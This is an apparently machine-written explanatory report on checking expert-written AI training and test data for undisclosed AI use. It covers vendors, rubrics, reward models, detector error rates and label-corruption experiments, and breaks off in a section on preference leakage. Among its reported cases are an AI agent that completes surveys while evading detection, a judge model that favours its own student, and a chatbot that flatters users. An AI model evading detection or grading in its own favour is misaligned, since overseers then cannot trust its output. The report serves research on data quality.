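# Quality assurance for expert-written AI training and test data when experts can use AI

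## What experts supply to AI developers and how it is checked

Quality assurance for expert-written AI data means making sure that the judgements an AI developer buys from specialists are correct and are the specialists' own. Developers pay doctors, lawyers, scientists, programmers and many other professionals to produce data for training and testing models. An expert contributor is a person who does this work, usually as a contractor. A data vendor is a company that recruits and manages contributors and sells their work. The buyer is the AI developer or evaluator that commissions the data and relies on it.

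Quality assurance has become harder because every contributor can now use a chatbot to compare, write and grade answers and to draft exam questions, and the output looks much like what the buyer ordered. Undisclosed AI assistance is the use of an AI model for part or all of a task without telling the buyer, whether or not a rule forbids it. An AI-copied answer is a label, rating or text that a contributor took from a model and submitted as their own. Vendors have dismissed contractors for using AI, but a buyer who has only the finished answer often cannot tell how it was produced.

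### The kinds of work

In a comparison, a contributor reads two model answers to the same request and decides which is better. *Mercor* (Kim, 2026), an investor-side profile of the data vendor of that name, describes board-certified physicians who rank competing diagnoses. The physicians assess the clinical reasoning, whether the answer considers the right alternative illnesses, and how well it would communicate with a patient.

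Writing example answers takes longer. A lawyer, for instance, writes the full legal analysis that a good assistant should have produced, and the developer trains its model to imitate the text, which the industry calls supervised fine-tuning. The model can therefore learn any errors in the analysis too.

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a person or a program grades an answer. In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tax work, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether closing the sale in October 2026 or in January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for excluding up to $250,000 of gain, but it didn't mention the deadline for meeting that requirement. Under the usual rules, a seller must have lived in the home for two of the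 five years before the sale, and Anna would stop meeting that condition around the end of August 2027. A tax professional writing a rubric could give one point for the correct conclusion and two for the warning about the deadline, so the agent's answer would earn one point out of three.

Rubrics for longer tasks are also longer. The first version of APEX, Mercor's test of models on banking, consulting, law and medicine, had 200 cases with an average of 29 criteria each, and about 100 experts helped to develop it, according to Kim. The criteria in some rubrics also have an order. In a later Mercor test of consumer tasks, an answer must meet a "hurdle" criterion, addressing what the user mainly wanted, before it can earn any other points.

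Grades come from applying a rubric to an answer. Fortune (2026) describes Mercor contractors who use a detailed rubric to judge how well an AI system has written a financial memo or legal brief. A model can now do much of this grading, but someone still has to write the criteria.

Contributors also write hard test questions, each with an answer key, which is the answer recorded as correct. A physicist might write a calculation problem that ends in a single number and record that number as the key. Buyers often want questions that current models get wrong, so a contributor may have to use a model to check whether a question is hard enough.

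### From a comparison to a trained model, and from a key to a score

A developer cannot have a physician review every answer that a model writes during training, so it trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the physician would prefer.

The process starts with pairs. The model under training writes two answers to the same prompt, A and B, and a contributor picks one. The reward model gives each answer a number, r(A) and r(B), and the developer adjusts the reward model until the answers that contributors chose tend to get the higher numbers. The usual rule for turning two scores into a prediction is

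P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores predict an even chance and a lead of two points predicts that the contributor will choose A about 88% of the time. After many thousands of comparisons the reward model can score answers that no person has read. The developer then has the first model write fresh answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the first model towards whatever scored high.

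A contributor's choices therefore affect training well beyond the pairs they compared. If tired physicians tended to pick the longer answer, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and training would then reward length in every later answer, including those on subjects the physicians never judged.

Scoring a test is simpler. The evaluator puts each question to the model, and a person or a program compares the final answer with the answer key. The score is the share of answers that match, so 370 matches on 500 questions is 74%. Answers are scored against the key even when the key is wrong, as it was for some questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test made of expert-written questions. On such a question, a model loses the point if it answers correctly and gains it if it makes the same mistake as the question's author.

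### One task, from buyer to contributor and back

Suppose a developer notices that its model gives correct tax advice but leaves out deadlines. The developer writes a specification for, say, 2,000 client questions with rubrics and sends the order to a vendor, which looks for accountants. According to Kim, applicants at Mercor have a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, and those selected for a project go through identity and background checks and sign a confidentiality agreement before they can log any hours.

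The accountant writes a question and a rubric and submits them. A reviewer, who may be another contractor, sends the work back with comments or passes it on. Fowler, a screenwriter and contributor whose essay Longreads featured in 2026, typed rubrics into a shared online table and waited on a round-the-clock Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Between February and April, she joined and then was dropped from seven projects on four platforms. The vendor delivers each batch after it passes review. The buyer then inspects a sample, rejects what it dislikes and trains on the rest.

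Little information passes along this chain besides the work itself. Contributors may know the customer only by a codename, and outsiders know even less. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva used public sources to map who supplies human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The map shows at least 30 intermediaries, 18 of them apparently working for Amazon alone. It is probably incomplete, since Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Silva also found vendors that got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Such a vendor has a lot to lose if it delivers a bad batch, but also if it admits to one, which matters when the vendor is the buyer's only source on how contributors did their work.

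More figures are public for Mercor than for any other vendor, but they need careful reading. Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, puts its network at more than five million experts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announces a funding round that valued the company at $20 billion. Far fewer work on a given day. According to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, Mercor pays more than $4 million a day to 30,000 contractors, or about $133 each. At the average rate of more than $95 an hour that Mercor reports, this covers less than an hour and a half of work a day, so the typical contractor works part-time or intermittently. The headcount may also be out of date, because Kim gives the same 30,000 for October 2025, when daily payouts were only a little above $1.5 million.

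Most of Mercor's revenue comes from a small group of customers. Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of their reporting, adds that roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors.

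Its largest rivals are Surge AI, which had revenue of $1.2 billion in 2024 and has about a million people in its network, and Scale AI, which had revenue of about $870 million that year. Meta then bought 49% of Scale, and OpenAI and Google stopped using it. Kim describes Turing, Micro1, Invisible Technologies and Handshake, a recruiting site for students, as being in the same business, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) adds Outlier and DataAnnotation. Nobody seems to have a good count of the experts who contribute to all these companies. Scale AI, which commissioned Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), puts the number of people who earn something from data annotation in the United States in the tens of thousands, including those whose work needs no special expertise.

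Pay varies widely by profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Fortune reported that the lowest rate in Mercor's January 2026 postings was $10, for bilingual contributors. The distinction between experts and ordinary online workers is not sharp. According to PYMNTS, experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

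### What the buyer is paying for

A model can draft a tax memo cheaply, so an accountant's memo at $95 an hour is worth buying only if it contains something the model lacks, such as the knowledge that sales can be delayed and that a client in Anna's position needs to hear about August 2027. The buyer also wants the accountants' mistakes to be independent, so that one accountant's mistake on a question doesn't make another accountant, or the model, more likely to get it wrong.

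Suppose the model overlooks a deadline in one question out of ten, and so does each of three accountants, with all four making their errors independently. The buyer has the accountants each write a rubric for every question and keeps the criteria that at least two of them include. When the model misses a deadline, the chance that two or more of the accountants also miss it is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, so the rubrics catch about 97 of every 100 of the model's omissions.

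If all three accountants instead paste the question into that same model and submit its output, any omission of the deadline will appear in all three rubrics. The rubrics will agree perfectly, so the buyer, who has paid for three people's work, won't catch the omission. The buyer loses both the experts' extra knowledge and the protection of asking several people. If it trains on these rubrics, the incomplete answer to Anna will get full marks.

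Human errors were never fully independent. Accountants who learned from the same textbook share some errors, and vague instructions can mislead a whole team in the same direction. Different models make partly different mistakes, so a contributor who copies from a rival company's model may still add a little new information. The copied answer can even be better than what the expert would have written unaided. The buyer has still paid far too much for it, because it could have used the model directly. But an accountant who starts from a model's draft, notices that a deadline is missing and adds it has supplied exactly what the buyer wanted.

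### Checks from before chatbots

Vendors and buyers were checking paid work long before experts could use AI to do it. They designed their checks to catch people who guessed, rushed or lacked the skill they had advertised.

The most common check is whether contributors agree. Several people do the same task, and the vendor looks into those who often differ from the rest. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree on half of all comparisons, so careful buyers correct for chance, typically with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two physicians who agree on 80% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. Contributors who copy from the same model will agree with one another more than honest ones do.

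A gold question is a task whose answer the buyer already knows, mixed in unmarked with ordinary tasks to test the contributor. Contributors who get too many wrong lose access to the project. A strong model gets most gold questions right, and on some subjects it will score higher than the expert named on the account.

In a second review, another person checks the finished work. The reviewer sees a fluent, complete and plausible text, which a strong model is good at producing, and the reviewer may be using one too.

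Minimum time limits assume that careful work takes a while, so a rubric that should take 40 minutes but arrives after three looks like a guess. A contributor who gets an answer from a model within seconds can wait and submit it at a plausible time. Maximum time limits do not help, because a model makes them easier to meet.

### Detection rate and false positive rate

Measuring how well a check for AI use works takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of AI-assisted items that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unassisted items that it flags. In a made-up example, a buyer runs a check on 1,000 rubrics, 200 of which contributors wrote with AI assistance.

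| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Unassisted | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%. Filling in such a table requires knowing which items actually had AI assistance, which is possible in an experiment but seldom in a live project.

The chance that a particular flag is correct depends on how common AI use is, as well as on these two rates. Here 160 of the 200 flags are correct, or four in five. If contributors had used AI on only 20 of the 1,000 rubrics, the same check would flag 16 of those and 49 of the unassisted ones, so about three in four flags would fall on people who had done their own work.

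## How often experts and other paid contributors use AI without saying so

A buyer who receives 1,000 rubrics has to estimate how many were written with AI assistance. Estimates for online work range from under 1% to more than two-thirds, mostly because researchers have counted different things. The most careful measurements are of people paid small amounts to take part in academic studies. Much of the public evidence about the physicians, lawyers and other specialists who train AI models comes from what contractors have told journalists.

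### Asking, counting, detecting and observing

The cheapest method is to ask contributors whether they have used AI. Those who broke a rule have a reason to deny it, and others forget. Zulkey (2024) reported in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. The true share is probably higher for both reasons.

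A list experiment estimates how many people have done something without asking any of them to admit it directly. Researchers give one randomly chosen group a short list of harmless statements and give another group the same list plus a sensitive one, such as having used AI on a paid task. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the average count is 1.30 in the first group and 1.44 in the second, the extra 0.14 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 14% of people have used AI on a paid task. The harmless statements add noise, so the method needs far more people than a direct question, and a cautious person can still leave the sensitive statement out of the count.

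Both methods usually estimate the share of people who have ever used AI, which can be much higher than the share of work affected. If every contributor used AI on one task in a hundred, the share of people would be 100% and the share of work would be 1%.

To detect AI use, a program or a reviewer looks for signs of it in the finished text or in the record of how the work was done, such as a large block of pasted text. If the work is only a rating, such as four out of five, there is no text to examine.

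Direct observation means obtaining contributors' chat histories and matching them to the tasks by time. It works for ratings as well as text, and it doesn't require guessing from writing style whether someone used AI. But contributors have to agree to share their histories, those with the most to hide may refuse, and a history from one chatbot doesn't show use of others.

### Medical summaries on Mechanical Turk in 2023

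An early estimate, in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid 44 workers a dollar per summary to condense abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into about 100 words. They expected each summary to take around four minutes.

The researchers first tried GPTZero, a commercial detector, but it detected only six of ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT. They then trained their own detector on 320 ChatGPT summaries and on human writing, mainly 128 summaries from a study that predated ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test texts correctly. Of the 46 distinct summaries that the workers submitted, it rated 21 (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic and 15 (33%) as more than 98% likely to be. The published estimate of 33–46% comes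 from these two shares. Because the sample is so small, the true share is more uncertain than that range suggests, with 95% confidence intervals extending from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes and used them to check the detector at its stricter setting. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, often from the abstract itself. Thirteen of these 41 summaries shared little text with the abstract, which suggests that the pasted text came from somewhere else, and the detector flagged ten of the 13. It cleared all five summaries that workers had typed in full, but five is too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still clear all five about 13% of the time.

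These figures are dated and come from a single task, which the researchers chose partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. The instructions also did not prohibit AI. Prohibiting it seems to help only partly. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that in later work by the same group, up to 24% of crowd workers used AI after the researchers explicitly asked them not to. The same paper describes a lab that repeatedly saw evident AI use in up to 45% of submissions. Some participants submitted sentences such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do."

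### Matching chat histories with submitted work

For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked workers about AI and examined their chats. In July 2026 they recruited 2,500 Prolific workers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, without screening for AI use. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes.

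The other 1,996 took part in a list experiment. Each person saw two lists, one with the sensitive statement and one without. The harmless statements included having started a study in the past 30 days and decided not to submit it. Comparing the answers gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a confidence interval of 9.7% to 18.7%. This overlaps with the interval for the direct question, 8.7% to 14.3%, so the two methods may have measured the same share. There is no clear sign that anonymity made people more willing to admit to AI use. Both methods also counted AI use that a study had permitted, so neither figure is a rate of rule-breaking.

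For the observational part, the researchers went back to 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an unrelated study. All of them used ChatGPT at least once a week. Of these, 425 also uploaded their Prolific records, and 408 had submissions suitable for the analysis. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

The researchers found that for 12,564 submissions, or 1.76%, the worker had sent ChatGPT at least one message between starting and finishing. They then used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to judge whether ChatGPT had answered any part of the task or added substance to an answer in those chats. The model did not count chats on unrelated subjects or chats in which ChatGPT only polished or translated what the worker had already written.

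By this definition, workers had AI assistance on 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The rate showed no detectable increase over more than three years, although chatbots became far more capable in that time. The lead author labelled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88, which gives a kappa of 0.76, a good but imperfect level of agreement. The disagreements matter less because even if every overlapping chat had been about the task, the share would have risen only to 1.76%.

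Yet 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. They had made about 1,750 submissions each on average, so they had many chances to use it. Only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions.

The 68% also suggests that the survey missed a good deal of AI use. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, and none of the other workers had, the true share of all surveyed workers would be about 43%, or three times what the list experiment found. Some people may have forgotten asking a chatbot a single question two years earlier, or never thought of it as help. The chat donors may also have completed more studies than the people in the survey. But if one in ten contributors tell a buyer they used AI, the buyer should probably assume the true share is higher.

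Twenty-one workers, 5% of the group, made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, or roughly 217 each. Without them, the overall rate falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. A buyer could therefore remove most AI use if it could identify a small share of contributors. AI use will also vary a lot between small projects. If one contributor in twenty is a heavy user, a project with 20 randomly chosen contributors has a 36% chance of including none and about an 8% chance of including three or more.

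Just over half of the assisted submissions (52.6%) involved a bounded answer, such as a choice, a rating or a number. Comparing two model answers and grading on a rubric both require answers of this kind. Prolific's own detector for AI assistance covers only open-ended answers. In 55% of assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation, that only the worker could properly give. Workers tended to consult it briefly, and 40% of assisted submissions contained a single exchange.

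The people who ran the studies seem to have noticed almost none of this AI use. They approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, against 99.7% of the unassisted ones. Of the submissions they approved or rejected, 60 had a chat that showed a ban on AI, and they approved all 60. The true number of violations may be much higher, since Sehgal and colleagues could see a study's rules only where they appeared in a chat.

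The 1% could be too high or too low. The study chose weekly ChatGPT users, which makes the figure higher than the rate for Prolific as a whole. But the researchers had only ChatGPT histories, and 76.5% of the donors used another chatbot more than once a month. They also couldn't see whether a worker had submitted what ChatGPT wrote. People willing to donate their chats may have had less to hide, although the donors who refused to share their Prolific records had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. The main analysis also left out submissions that took more than two hours, and many expert tasks take that long.

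### Why the estimates range so widely

Sehgal and colleagues put earlier published estimates between 0% and 35%. Adding their own results and the 2023 figures widens the range further.

| Share | Of what | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Prolific submissions by weekly ChatGPT users | Chat histories | Sehgal and colleagues |
| 11% | Prolific workers who had ever used AI on a study | Direct question | Sehgal and colleagues |
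| 14% | Prolific workers who had ever used AI on a study | List experiment | Sehgal and colleagues |
| About 33% | Online survey takers who had used AI to answer questions | Direct question | Zulkey |
| 33–46% | Summaries of medical abstracts on Mechanical Turk | Text detector | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| 68% | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a Prolific study | Chat histories | Sehgal and colleagues |

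The lowest and highest figures in the table come from the same 408 people and chats, but one counts submissions and the other counts workers. Readers can learn little from a rate of AI use unless they know which of the two it counts.

Differences between tasks explain much of the remaining variation in estimates of AI use. A worker paid a dollar to summarise a medical abstract can save several minutes by pasting it into a chatbot, while someone clicking through a short opinion survey saves almost nothing. Researchers who study AI use have tended to choose tasks where workers have a strong incentive to use it, so their estimates can be right for those tasks but far too high for the same workers' other work.

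### The dispute over contaminated surveys

Survey researchers have argued since 2025 about how serious a problem AI-generated answers are. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, started the dispute by showing that an autonomous AI agent could complete surveys from a simple prompt, give coherent answers and evade existing detection methods. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a person. In early 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets, and Westwood and Frederick replied with what they called evidence of "real and substantial" contamination.

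Van der Stigchel and colleagues had based part of their case on patterns in response times. Chetverikov (2026) argued in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers could not establish that bots were present, but maintained that online studies are still in danger.

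Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make broader criticisms in *Reply to Westwood*. They think Westwood's paper fails to distinguish between a person who gets a chatbot's help with some answers, a person who hands an agent a link to a survey, and an agent that lives on a survey platform and takes part repeatedly with no person involved. An agent working alone would have to build a credible account history and pass identity and device checks, and Westwood never tested whether one could. They also argue that Westwood and Frederick's rate of presumed AI assistance is probably inflated, because nothing indicates that the pair used established methods to prevent and detect AI use before counting. They further object that Westwood withheld the agent's code and that Westwood and Frederick did not provide their questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis. *PNAS*, which had published the other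 side, rejected the reply in May 2026.

The five critics have interests of their own, since Gordon works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise it. Gordon also led a study, funded by Prolific, of how many survey responses come from AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies contained text that a person had probably not written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk.

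In Prolific's own test, its detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. With only 124 human surveys, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so every flag on the 12 better platforms could be a mistake. Gordon believes that most of the flagged responses came from scripted bots rather than chatbots, because their quality was poor and the chatbots that the team tried on the same survey did better than people. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, pointed out that outsiders can't verify any of this because Prolific has not released the detector.

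Rothschild and colleagues seem closer to the truth about how much AI use there is now. Westwood and Frederick assumed a rate of 4.4% when they projected an effect on survey results. Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, found less than a quarter of that rate for ChatGPT, so other chatbots would have to account for more than three times as much assistance as ChatGPT to close the gap. This doesn't refute Westwood's warning about what agents can do, and the rate could rise by next year. But most of the dispute is about agents that replace the respondent, and a buyer of expert data has more reason to worry about a real, licensed accountant who asks a chatbot for the answer.

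### What AI trainers and their reviewers report

The fullest account of undisclosed AI use among paid AI trainers is *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI's projects, some of which have more than ten thousand contractors. In one of these projects, Project Lily, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the answers. Their checks include whether ChatGPT flatters the user or presents itself as human.

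Two of the contractors said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One claimed to see it "all the time" and said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor did not enjoy the job and "just needed a little boost."

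Some contractors review other people's work, partly to catch AI use. Their written instructions forbid GPTZero and every other AI detector as unreliable. The reviewers may not use AI themselves, even Grammarly or a translation tool, to review work or write comments on it. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots (such as too many em dashes), and work that arrives very quickly. Under the instructions, they must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and may not tell contributors why they suspect AI, because contributors who know the signs can hide them.

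Contractors also post doubtful examples in Slack channels and ask one another whether AI wrote them. "Usually the answer is yes," one of them told Cox. This doesn't show how common AI use is, because people post only what already looks suspicious, and the colleagues who reply are guessing too. "Tons" is no more precise, since a hundred dismissals among 5,000 contractors would seem like a lot to people hearing about them but would be only 2% of the workforce.

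Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. A Mercor spokesperson said that the company's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in systems to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes any expert whose AI use it confirms. The reply did not include the number of experts removed. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the excerpts in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

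A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, described spoiling the data without using AI. This person either chose between model answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. Hundreds of others were rating answers too, so the contractor wasn't sure that it made much difference, "but it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse." A check for AI use wouldn't catch such a person, but a check of how often raters agree might, since someone who always picks the worse of two answers will agree with careful colleagues less often than someone choosing at random.

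Workers gave similar accounts in an article that Infrapink, a forum user, quoted around the start of July 2026. A trainer identified as Alice felt "not in the slightest" guilty about using ChatGPT for training tasks. She said only the sloppiest users get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid em dashes and other familiar signs of AI writing. Another trainer, Bob, had used AI against the rules on tasks for the training platform Outlier, which then promoted him to a role catching others who did the same. He looked for chatbots in screenshots of workers' desktops, which Outlier took at random intervals with a program called Hubstaff. He said management "vacillated between light tolerance to outright banning." Fast Company has reported that Outlier has also taken steps to stop people from using ChatGPT to write answers that are meant to be human.

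The quotations probably come from a New Scientist investigation that Benja (2026) summarised for Albanian readers a week later in *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*. According to that summary, many of the people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots for their tasks, against company rules. These accounts show that the practice exists and that some people go undetected long enough to be promoted. They don't show how common it is. They also include little about the workers' qualifications, so they may not be typical of physicians or lawyers.

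Experts may use AI more than the 1% found on Prolific suggests. Workers there were more likely to use ChatGPT on submissions that took longer and paid better, and those who used it more in general also used it more on their tasks. Expert tasks are long and well paid, and many involve writing, as the summary task on Mechanical Turk did. Contributors who have to write questions that current models get wrong may already have a chatbot open.

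Experts, however, have stronger incentives not to use AI without saying so. Prolific's workers faced almost no risk of losing a payment, while a Mercor contractor can lose a job that pays $95 an hour. Someone who works by the hour also gains less from finishing early than someone who earns a dollar per summary, unless they bill for hours they didn't work. It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger. The rate of undisclosed use probably also varies a lot between projects, so buyers have reason to measure it in the data they have bought.

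### Correcting a flagged share

Most buyers who try this will start from a detector, and the share of items that a detector flags is not the share with AI assistance. Some flags fall on unassisted work, and some assisted work escapes. Write p for the true share of AI-assisted items, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. Then

flagged share = p × D + (1 − p) × F

and solving for p gives

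true share = (flagged share − F) / (D − F)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-assisted rubrics and 2% of unassisted ones. If it flags 60 of 1,000 rubrics, the true share of assisted rubrics is (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5%. Roughly 51 rubrics were therefore assisted, and the detector flagged 41 of them, along with 19 of the 949 unassisted ones.

If the false positive rate is 6% instead, the estimate is zero, because the detector would flag about 60 of 1,000 rubrics even if nobody had used AI. At 7% the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible. That result suggests that the detector's false positive rate on these rubrics is lower than assumed, or that chance produced unusually few flags.

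The detection rate can also mislead, because it usually comes from model-written text that nobody tried to disguise. If contributors do what Alice does and the detector catches only 40% of their work, the same 60 flags, with false positives at 2%, imply a true share of about 10.5%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the detection and false-positive rates, which the buyer may never have measured on its own kind of material. The buyer can measure false positives by running the detector on similar work that predates chatbots, as the Mechanical Turk researchers could with their older summaries, or on work that contributors write under supervision.

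Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. Even if both rates were known exactly, 60 flags in 1,000 would be compatible with a true share from about 3% to 7%.

Detector errors matter most when AI use is rare. In the 2023 study, a detection rate of 98% and an assumed false positive rate of 2% would change the estimate only from 46% to 45%. If AI use were at the 1% found on Prolific, a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2% would flag 2.8% of submissions, nearly three times the true share.

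## What AI-copied data does to a model or a test, and which help to allow

How much undisclosed AI use a buyer can tolerate depends on the damage it does. Random errors weaken what a reward model learns. Answers copied from one AI model push the reward model in a particular direction, and on close questions a fairly small share of them can reverse the result. But AI help can also improve the data, so a buyer who knows where the damage comes from can allow a good deal of that help.

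### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on deliberately mislabeled comparisons. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two chatbot answers. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, then tested the models on 8,552 other pairs with unaltered labels.

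The apparent damage depended heavily on how Wu measured it. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the person chose. The reward margin is how much higher that score is, on average. The smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30%. A buyer who checked only accuracy would probably not have noticed the damage from swapping 10% of labels.

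The formula that links scores to preferences explains why. Suppose 90% of contributors would prefer answer A to answer B, which gives A a lead of 2.2 points. If someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, A appears to win only 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and its lead shrinks to 0.7 points. The pair still counts as correct because A remains ahead.

A smaller lead is harmful because irrelevant features then matter more. In Wu's smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. Even with 10% swapped, the model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, although some of those differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

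Wu also used the reward models to select answers, which is closer to how developers use them. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and a model trained on the original labels graded the picks. When half the labels were wrong, the picks were no better than random. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

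These thresholds are rough guides. Commercial reward models typically have 7 billion parameters or more, and they may tolerate more noise, as the larger of Wu's two models did. The labels also contained errors before Wu swapped any, since the dataset's annotators agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. Swapping labels also does more damage than guessing, because a contributor who picks at random will match the careful choice half the time. Guessing would therefore have to affect about a third of all labels to halve the margin in the smaller model, and about two-thirds in the larger.

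### Why copying from one model is worse than guessing

Copying an AI's answer changes a label only where the model and the expert disagree. If they disagree on 30% of comparisons and contributors copy one label in six, 5% of the labels change. That is of little concern by Wu's thresholds, but those are based on random swaps in both directions, whereas copying changes labels only toward the model's preferences.

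Suppose physicians compare short answers with longer ones that contain the same facts. They favour the short answer in 52% of their judgements, while the chatbot that some of them consult favours it in 40%. If contributors copy a share c of the labels, the short answer wins

0.52 × (1 − c) + 0.40 × c = 0.52 − 0.12c

of the time. This reaches 50% when c is one-sixth. Beyond that point the reward model learns to prefer longer answers, which is the opposite of what the physicians think.

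| Share of labels affected | Short answer wins, if copied from the chatbot | Short answer wins, if swapped at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 10% | 50.8% | 51.6% |
| One-sixth | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 30% | 48.4% | 50.8% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 50.0% |

Buying more comparisons reduces random error but does not correct the error caused by copying. With 600 comparisons, chance alone can move the result by about four points in either direction, and with 60,000 by less than half a point. If 30% of the labels are copies, the larger order still gives the wrong answer and makes the buyer more confident in it.

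The share of copied labels that a dataset can tolerate depends on how evenly the experts are split. If the experts choose their majority answer in E% of judgements and the model chooses it in M%, the majority flips when the copied share reaches (E − 50) / (E − M). If the physicians had favoured the short answer 80% of the time, contributors would have had to copy three-quarters of the labels to reverse the result.

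Close calls also seem to matter more in training. Wu found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. This is a problem for buyers because close calls are probably where experts and chatbots disagree most, and where a tired expert is most tempted to ask a chatbot.

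Sehgal and colleagues found a 1% rate of ChatGPT assistance on Prolific. Copying at that rate would move the physicians' 52% only to 51.9%. But a few heavy users account for most of the assistance on Prolific, and in a project with six equally productive physicians, one who copies everything supplies one-sixth of the labels.

### When related models write the data and grade the result

A model that grades another model's answers may grade them too high if it, or a closely related model, wrote some of the other model's training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this problem and measured it.

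Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. They compared the three resulting "student" models in pairs on two public sets of questions, using the three large models as judges. For each pair, they compared the win rate a judge gave its own student with the average of the rates that student got from the two students' judges. For example, if GPT-4o gave its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student and Gemini gave that same student 40%, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's figure would be 20% higher than the average.

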